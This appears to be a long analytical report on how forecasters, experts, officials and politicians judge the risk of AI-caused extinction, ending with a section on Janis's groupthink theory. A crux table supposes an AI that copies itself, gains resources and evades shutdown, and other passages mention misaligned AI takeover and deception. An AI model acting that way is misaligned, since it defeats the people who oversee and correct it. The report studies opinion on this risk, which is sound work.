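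### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tested the complaint about format with a smaller and much more intensive exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of the concerned participants.

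This exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

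The forecasters were predicting the risk of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment without such a collapse would not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
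| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics' arguments did not cause most of this change. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive. Only one mentioned the kind of point the debate was meant to bring out, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

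Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have kept the two sides from agreeing. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong in a row, and that the concerned thought survival required many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument. Still, 80 hours is far more time than most people spend considering an opinion they reject.

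The camps' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being because of AI. The median forecast for at least one of these happening was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Both camps also thought that by 2100 AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed mostly about how soon such systems would dominate. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

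The disagreement reflected different habits of thought. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues spent much of the project looking for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates for 2100. They collected about 250 ideas and asked for forecasts on several dozen. Participants said how likely each event was and what their 2100 estimate would be if it happened, and the organisers calculated what the estimate would be if it didn't. A good crux has a decent chance of going either way and a large effect on the 2100 estimate.

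| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
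| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not fit together as one person's forecasts would. The medians are also unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on what they would think if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median went up to 37%. On a fuller version of the question, meant to take an hour, it went down to 17%. Perhaps they had thought in the meantime about how governments would react, but it is hard to tell with 11 people in a group.

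The question in the first row was among the best for bringing the camps together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Many questions on subjects that dominate public argument had no value for the median person in either camp, including whether AI would lift American economic growth to 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before release.

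The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something surprising had happened. Trust between the groups was uneven, since the concerned participants would change their views a fair amount if superforecasters became more worried, while the median sceptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

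### Whether stubbornness explains the gap

The results don't single out either side as dogmatic, though people who dislike the AI risk community will naturally see dogmatism there. In relative terms, both groups' medians barely moved, and both groups named events that would change their estimates severalfold.

There is also a mathematical reason why the sceptics could not expect to move much. A consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a chance *q* of ending up at 1% or higher. Then

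*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *q* ≤ 10%

Such a person can be perfectly open-minded and still see at least a 90% chance of staying below 1%. Anyone with a very low estimate will look immovable most of the time, and so will anyone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain.

Many of the concerned participants had been hearing the sceptics' arguments for years, so hearing them again gave them no reason to update. The organisers also picked people with strong and considered views on opposite sides, who are the least likely to change their minds. Two groups of ordinary researchers might have converged more.

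This doesn't quite clear them. If you regard someone as just as well informed and careful as you are, learning that their estimate is 200 times lower than yours should shake your confidence, even before they explain why. Neither group's confidence was shaken. Each must have thought the other less reliable on this question, and neither has a record of forecasting events a century away that would justify that belief. The failure to converge is decent evidence that many people in this debate are too sure of their own judgement, but we can't tell from it which of them are wrong.

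### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, and AI had improved faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the results of three standard language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

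| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030. The experts did better here, but the four results aren't independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in areas where little occurred. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may expect technology in general to move quickly and happened to be less wrong about AI.

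The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group's forecasters beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue.

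The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. The result therefore supports neither camp. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, however, so a person's score is weak evidence of how well they understand it.

A follow-up survey in 2022 gives some indication of how much the surprise about AI should raise the superforecasters' estimate. They gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the median estimate of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if such AI arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. By the group's own figures, then, a superforecaster who came to accept that such AI would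 arrive by 2070 should have more than quadrupled the estimate, though it would still have been a sixth of the experts'.

### What forecasters said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in waves. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

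Superforecasters were thus more worried than experts about a disaster of this size, and both were much more worried than the public. Forecasters thought that if such a disaster happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. They most often imagined cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The botnet that Amodei described in September would easily qualify, but so would a long power cut that AI caused by mistake, so we can infer almost nothing about human survival from a 62% forecast for events like these.

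The wave also covered catastrophes, using the 2022 tournament's definitions. Experts answered under two scenarios for AI by 2030. AI is a capable assistant if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work if progress is rapid.

| AI-caused catastrophe (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
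| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such catastrophes to AI if progress was rapid, and roughly 30% if it was slow. Some of those who were less worried expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before deaths reached that scale.

In 2022 the tournament's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, with no assumption about the pace of progress. The LEAP experts gave a lower figure even when told to assume very rapid progress. A likelier explanation than falling concern is that the panels recruited different people, and that the tournament, with its many effective altruists, leaned toward concern. AI improved enormously between the two exercises, so it would be strange if experts had simply become less worried. The institute's summary of the LEAP wave includes no extinction forecast to compare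 directly with the 2022 figures, and the institute announced that the next wave would deal with the benefits of AI.

### Whether the superforecasters should prevail

People who think the fear of AI is overblown often cite the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. One can argue for deferring to superforecasters because they have a proven record, no career in AI safety to protect, and long practice in weighing other people's arguments. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk, which would be a reason to favour low estimates if skill at predicting others' forecasts tracks accuracy.

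The superforecasters' advantage over the experts came from better predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Many of the superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight.

Superforecasters' record also covers the wrong kind of question. In one large comparison with other competitors, questions stayed open for 214 days on average. Most dramatic things that could happen in that time don't, so forecasters who bet on the status quo will score well, as the simple no-change rule did in the tournament. The same approach would fail badly if the world changed sharply. AI progress since 2022 has been a mild example of such a change, and the superforecasters predicted it less accurately than the experts.

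Nor will waiting until 2100 settle the matter. If humanity survives, an observer should compare how probable each group thought survival was:

99.62% / 97% ≈ 1.03

If humanity survives, that outcome will barely help show which group forecast better, because it favours the superforecasters over the experts by a factor of just 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be left to record it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

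Some forecasters with good records see a substantial risk. Samotsvety, a small group known for strong results in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe came before advanced AI existed. This figure isn't comparable with 0.38%, because takeover is a broader outcome than extinction and only 13 people answered. When a reader asked about the conflict, the institute replied that its tournament had more people and paid them for their forecasts, while Samotsvety may have thought for longer and known more about the technology.

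The format of the question might matter here too. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds, but nobody has tested this on the tournament's participants. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities, which sounds plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of several hundred.

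A reader who can't tell which camp is right shouldn't simply adopt the lower number. Suppose you give the concerned participants a 10% chance of being right and the sceptics 90%. Taking the two final medians from the adversarial collaboration, your own estimate should be

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

That is nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure of 0.12%, even though you think the sceptics are very probably right. Only someone almost certain that they are right could end up near their figure. One objection is that this arithmetic gives influence to anyone who names a big enough number. If you gave a crank who is sure the world will end a 1% chance of being right, he would add a percentage point to your estimate. So the weight you give each side has to depend on evidence that its judgment on this question is reliable, and a record of forecasting elections doesn't provide much of that for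 either side.

The sceptics in the collaboration still took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who put the chance of extinction by AI at well under 1% still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

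## What politicians, officials and business leaders think

A politician's support for regulation reveals little about how likely they think an AI disaster is, since some superforecasters who put the chance of extinction by AI at about 1% still wanted governments to act on it. Politicians seldom give a probability. Researchers can count their speeches, bills and signatures, but politicians choose these with an audience in mind. Anonymous surveys reduce that problem, though few reach people with real power and fewer still ask about extinction.

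### Surveys of officials and executives

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. They surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, changes far too large to be sampling error.

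None of the survey's 17 questions about particular effects mentioned extinction. They covered topics such as surveillance, jobs, mental health and war between great powers, and 56% thought AI would make such a war more likely. About half of the officials (52%) didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make any soon. Their gloom probably resembled the general public's more than it reflected special knowledge.

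National security officials are better informed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) presents a survey of 111 of them, including retired generals and former members of the National Security Council staff. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 93% had worked on AI policy in some way. The respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July, so news of the attack on Hugging Face can hardly have influenced them. Most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years. More than half said the risk of humans losing control of AI, possibly leading to catastrophe, was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

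That last result is hard to interpret. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk and thinks the risk is one in a thousand gives the same answer as someone who would accept 5% and thinks it is 50%. The figure also includes people who think the risk is exactly at the acceptable level, who presumably accept it.

The 111 respondents also don't represent officials in general, because the institute sought out people with relevant experience, and those already worried about AI were probably more willing to answer 70 questions. Its partner in the survey was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. However, the respondents did not simply defer to AI companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they worried the government's dependence on the industry for expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies steer their own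 regulators.

The best-known poll of business leaders dates from June 2023, when Yale University asked 119 chief executives at one of its summits whether AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 34% said it could within ten years, another 8% said within five, and 58% said it could never happen. Newspapers accurately reported that 42% of the chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years, but the word "could" leaves open how likely they thought this was. The poll took place about two weeks after the one-sentence warning about extinction, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, and most of the companies involved did not build AI.

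The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, conducted a larger survey of elites for *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). More than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and elsewhere judged 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th in severity over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. The Forum suggests that respondents see the danger as distant, or as part of something else, such as misinformation or war.

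Another question in the same survey asked respondents to choose the top risk of 2026. AI came eighth, chosen by only 4%. Because each person had one choice, a small group with strong feelings could put AI eighth for 2026 even though it ranked 30th over two years.

AI's fifth place over ten years is weak evidence of concern about extinction, since job losses or biased decisions would also be adverse outcomes. We also can't easily tell whether concern has grown, because the closest 2022 category, "adverse tech advances", covered all technology. It ranked eighth over ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

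### Counting what members of Congress say

Polls of congressional staff are small and mostly deal with legislation, and the results cited here don't show what aides think about whether AI might kill everyone. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that 11% of senior aides thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before the end of its term. An earlier edition, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), had 85 respondents, which would give a margin of error of nearly 11 points even if they were a random sample. In another survey, described in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

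The best evidence of what members of Congress think is what they have said in public. For *What Washington says about AGI*, Roe (January 2026) used one AI model to search for every member's statements and another to score them. Roughly 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and the search found nothing substantial from 151. Most of the members who worried most about extinction were Democrats. But about a third of the members Roe lists as taking the technology seriously were only or mainly afraid of losing a race to China, which is a reason to build it faster.

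By November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, had counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The eightfold increase since January is not a reliable measure of growth in concern, because taking catastrophic risk seriously is a lower bar than the one Roe used, and an election had changed who was being counted. Amram, who hopes Congress will act on the risk, had the AI model Claude assign the grades, then checked nearly all the senators' grades but checked the House less thoroughly.

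Some alarm in Congress predates Coxon's resignation. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that at a House hearing on China in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable at which members shared their fears about AI, some of which are listed in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). One Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, while a Republican worried that a model might be too careful, with moral scruples that stopped American forces from using lethal force.

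Political scientists use the term "position-taking" for making a public statement for the credit it brings. David Mayhew introduced the idea in 1974 to explain why members of Congress put so much effort into speeches and bills that have no chance of changing anything. Such a statement may be sincere, but we'd expect people who don't believe it to make it too if their voters or donors like it.

Some members of Congress adjusted their stated positions on AI when a journalist at the news site NOTUS asked about them. For *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, she sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills, then emailed every member to check. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff called and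 wrote anxiously to say that the label was too simple. Dave Min of California had told a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands". After her email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, which was to describe its member as very positive.

Without those corrections, nearly 70% of the Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive. It is unclear which version the Democrats believed, but the emails show that many were uncomfortable being seen as against AI, even though most of the public wanted it slowed down. A researcher quoted in the article points to the AI industry's campaign money as one reason.

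Statements are better evidence when they could hurt the politician who makes them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, attacks AI companies while his president promotes them, and gains less from his party for it than a Democrat would. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, told an interviewer that he had become much more worried over the previous five years because evolution so often produces deception. He seems unlikely to have made up such a technical argument to please voters in Illinois. Don Beyer, another Democrat, who has been taking a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a one in a thousand chance of humanity's end was too much to ignore. His number is useful because it shows that someone could put the risk at less than a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate and still be included among the worried in every count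 of this kind.

### What a signature shows

Signing an open letter shows more commitment than making a passing remark. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent deep learning researcher, signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the three leading AI companies. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign it. He thought that AI was nowhere near capable of threatening humanity, and that engineers would make it safe as they improved it, as they had done with aircraft.

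The signatures showed that insiders had such fears too. But the sentence they signed contains no probability or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, as could people who wanted to stop AI research and people who wanted to lead it.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, signed. A year later, when he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, he told Politico that he would need to know the specific threat before legislating on the most advanced models. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes him as saying, "Okay, maybe we should be scared." Roe's January 2026 list places him among the members most concerned about safety. Lieu may have changed his mind twice, or he may have believed all along that the danger was real but that nobody had yet proposed a sensible law against it.

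In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this one. Critics said that the statement was too vague to turn into law, and asked how scientists could ever agree that superintelligence was safe without building some of it. Signing it implies a view on policy, but someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign out of fear for jobs or human dignity.

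Tens of thousands of members of the public signed the statement online. The total can only grow, and it doesn't show what share of any group agrees, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign.

The British campaign group ControlAI comes closer to providing that. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, writes that by January 2026 the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had brought over 110 British lawmakers into a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security. The two houses of Parliament have roughly 1,450 members, so the coalition's share of them all is

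110 / 1,450 ≈ 8%

If we instead divide 110 by the 200 who had a briefing, the share is 55%. Both figures could mislead. Most of the 1,450 never met the campaign, and refusing to sign is different from never having heard of it. The 200 include lawmakers from other countries, and, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* notes, some politicians signed without a meeting. Those who agree to a meeting about extinction are also probably more interested than their colleagues.

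Signatures also aren't independent of each other. ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes an aim of building "common knowledge" by showing lawmakers that others share their concern. If that works, the hundredth lawmaker signs partly because 99 others have, so the total is a poor measure of how many people reached the view by themselves. The hundredth lawmaker may still be sincere, since a politician may have been worried for years but afraid of looking foolish.

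The group also drafted a bill to prevent superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Introducing one does little more than state a position, though Sobel's position is unusual.

### Positions in the autumn of 2026

Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) described the reaction to Coxon's resignation on Capitol Hill as a panic. Within days, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting plans to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). Other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a way for AI companies to make money. They seemed to trust the technology but not the companies that make it, according to *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) in Raw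 Story, a left-leaning outlet.

Trump called the warnings a hoax, and by the end of September he had signed a voluntary accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety but relies on the companies to police themselves. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down that month, and Huang had opposed it. Both signed, so signing the accord doesn't show what any of the seven signatories believes about extinction.

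Sanders takes the opposite position to Trump. He told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the best-informed people say we can't control, and he has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* adds that developers would face 20 years in prison. Bannon, who agrees with Sanders on little else, also supports a ban. Neither has an obvious reason to flatter the AI companies, and their parties' leaders did not ask them to take this view, so both are more likely to be sincere.

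Extinction is only one of Sanders's reasons, however. In April he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI threatens jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race" (reproduced in part in Currier, 2026). Before he proposed the ban, he already wanted to stop the construction of data centres and share AI's profits with the public. He would probably still want much of the same legislation if he thought superintelligence would be harmless.

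The executives' views are harder to pin down. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or something less permanent, and he gave no date. Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", but gave no probability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the companies' message as "a good chance that human life ends", which is more specific than either remark. Altman signed the 2023 warning and supported outside evaluators in September 2026, but Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complains that Altman has also told the world to accept some bad things in exchange for AI's benefits. These positions are consistent for someone who believes that the benefits are enormous and the risk of extinction is real.

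Many politicians are infuriated that AI executives both promise prosperity and predict doom. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints from lawmakers and White House advisers that executives switch between the two, sometimes in the same appearance. John Curtis, a Republican senator, said the executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces". Bernie Moreno, another Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Khanna said that nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety.

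Those who share this irritation disagree about the risk. Moreno objects to the warnings because he thinks they frighten people, while Khanna takes the executives' attitude to danger as a reason to regulate them. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, told Curi that his party should make an election issue of the industry's political money and its data centres. He was describing a campaign strategy, but he may well also believe what he said. In January Roe found him saying that advanced AI could make democracy collapse.

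The legislation that caused the most friction was not about extinction. A bill that Anthropic proposed in October defined a catastrophic AI incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths, and critics objected to the threshold. Politicians can argue about that definition without taking a position on whether humanity will survive.

### After the midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Musk shared her post with the comment "It's a Brave New World." A month later Sanders said Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency.

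Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that he thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing in the election. The election changed who has the power to pass laws, but there is less evidence that sitting politicians changed their minds about the risk, because Ansari's party had been the more critical one all along and Sanders had been calling for action since 2025.

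Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 House members. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members. The Republican senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI, and Wiblin suspects that many other Republicans are privately sympathetic. If he is right, counts of public statements understate Republican concern, just as they may have understated Democratic criticism when nervous press officers asked for softer labels. We'll only find out if voting for a bill becomes less risky for Republicans.

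Most of the proposals now in Congress are milder than a ban. AP lists federal safety standards, independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. People worried about extinction could support all of these, as could people worried only about cyberattacks. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their bills with the framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Congress might pass a compromise on those terms without deciding whether extinction is a serious possibility.

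### Elites compared with the public

No survey has asked voters and the people who govern them the same question about extinction. American adults, national security officials and chief executives surveyed by Yale all answered different questions, so their answers can't show which group is most worried. Elites and the public do rank the danger similarly. The World Economic Forum's respondents placed AI near the bottom of their two-year ranking, and few American voters named it among their top two issues.

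The parties are much further apart in Congress than among voters.

| Group | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, September 2026 (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| US adults, October 2026 (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | High risk of extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Local officials, 2023 (Hatz and colleagues) | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
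| Members of Congress, 2026 (NOTUS) | Generally critical of AI in public | Nearly 60% | Under 15% | About 45 points |

The table probably exaggerates the difference, because its last row covers public statements and the others cover survey answers. Unlike a Republican voter answering a pollster, a Republican congressman who shares his voters' doubts has to consider what Trump will say about him. Local officials from the two parties largely agreed about what AI would do and differed more about what government should do. The gap in Congress may therefore have more to do with views on regulation and loyalty to the president than with beliefs about the risk.

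Elites also seem less keen than the public to slow AI down. More than three-quarters of American adults told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, yet none of the leading proposals AP lists would directly limit the speed of development. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow development, and a new campaign group, Irreplaceable, is spending at least a million dollars campaigning to halt all work on the most advanced models. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks that even politicians who favour leaving the industry unrestricted know their position is untenable, and that it will collapse suddenly.

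Politicians could also influence voters. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on issues that divide the parties, people tend to adopt the opinions of politicians on their own side. If AI becomes one of those issues, Republican voters could start to share their representatives' optimism, and the broad public support for slowing down could shrink before Congress acts on it.

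## When agreement among experts is evidence and when it is groupthink

If voters take their opinion of AI from their party, their agreement is no evidence about AI, however many of them there are. Experts can copy each other too. Their agreement is evidence for a belief only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the belief were false. People who suspect that the experts would have agreed anyway often call the agreement groupthink, a word the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in the early 1970s as the name of a theory about small groups.

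### Janis's theory

In 1961 President Kennedy and some of the ablest people in American government approved an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, which quickly collapsed. In *Groupthink*, Janis tried to explain how they could have made such a bad decision. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He thought they kept quiet more because they had absorbed the group's norms than out of fear, so each of them was inclined to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposed was sound.

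*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) summarises the full version of the theory, in which cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who promotes a preferred solution, lacks methodical procedures, or consists of people with the same background and ideology. It is also more likely when a threat puts the group under stress and members see little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or when recent failures or a moral dilemma have lowered their self-esteem.

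Janis listed eight symptoms and illustrated them from the history of American foreign policy.

| Symptom | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Told that the navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, the admiral at Pearl Harbor joked that they might be just offshore. |
| Collective rationalisation | Asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing didn't bring North Vietnam to talks, officials answered that another four weeks would. |
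| Belief in the group's own morality | President Johnson's advisers treated heavy civilian casualties as one of four factors to average when they chose bombing targets. |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubtful adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger attacked the Cuban plan in a memo but hardly spoke against it in meetings. |
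| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his two most senior secretaries held very different assumptions about the invasion and didn't reveal them. |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pushing his objections because the president had decided. |

According to the theory, a group with these symptoms is likely to fail because it considers too few options and objectives and doesn't re-examine the risks of the plan it prefers or the merits of the ones it rejected. It also consults few experts, favours information that supports its plan, and doesn't prepare for setbacks.

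Janis built the theory from four fiascos: Pearl Harbor, the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up as another case of groupthink. The missile crisis is his best comparison, because Kennedy handled it with essentially the same people who had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, but had changed how they worked. Janis drew on this when he recommended that leaders hold back their own preference at the start, that outside experts challenge the group, and that members air their remaining doubts at a "second-chance" meeting. But if the same people decided badly in 1961 and well in 1962, their procedures are a likelier cause of the difference than their cohesion.

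### How the theory has fared

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years, although the word had entered a Webster's dictionary within three years of Janis's 1972 book. They found it ironic that so many people had uncritically accepted a theory about uncritical agreement.

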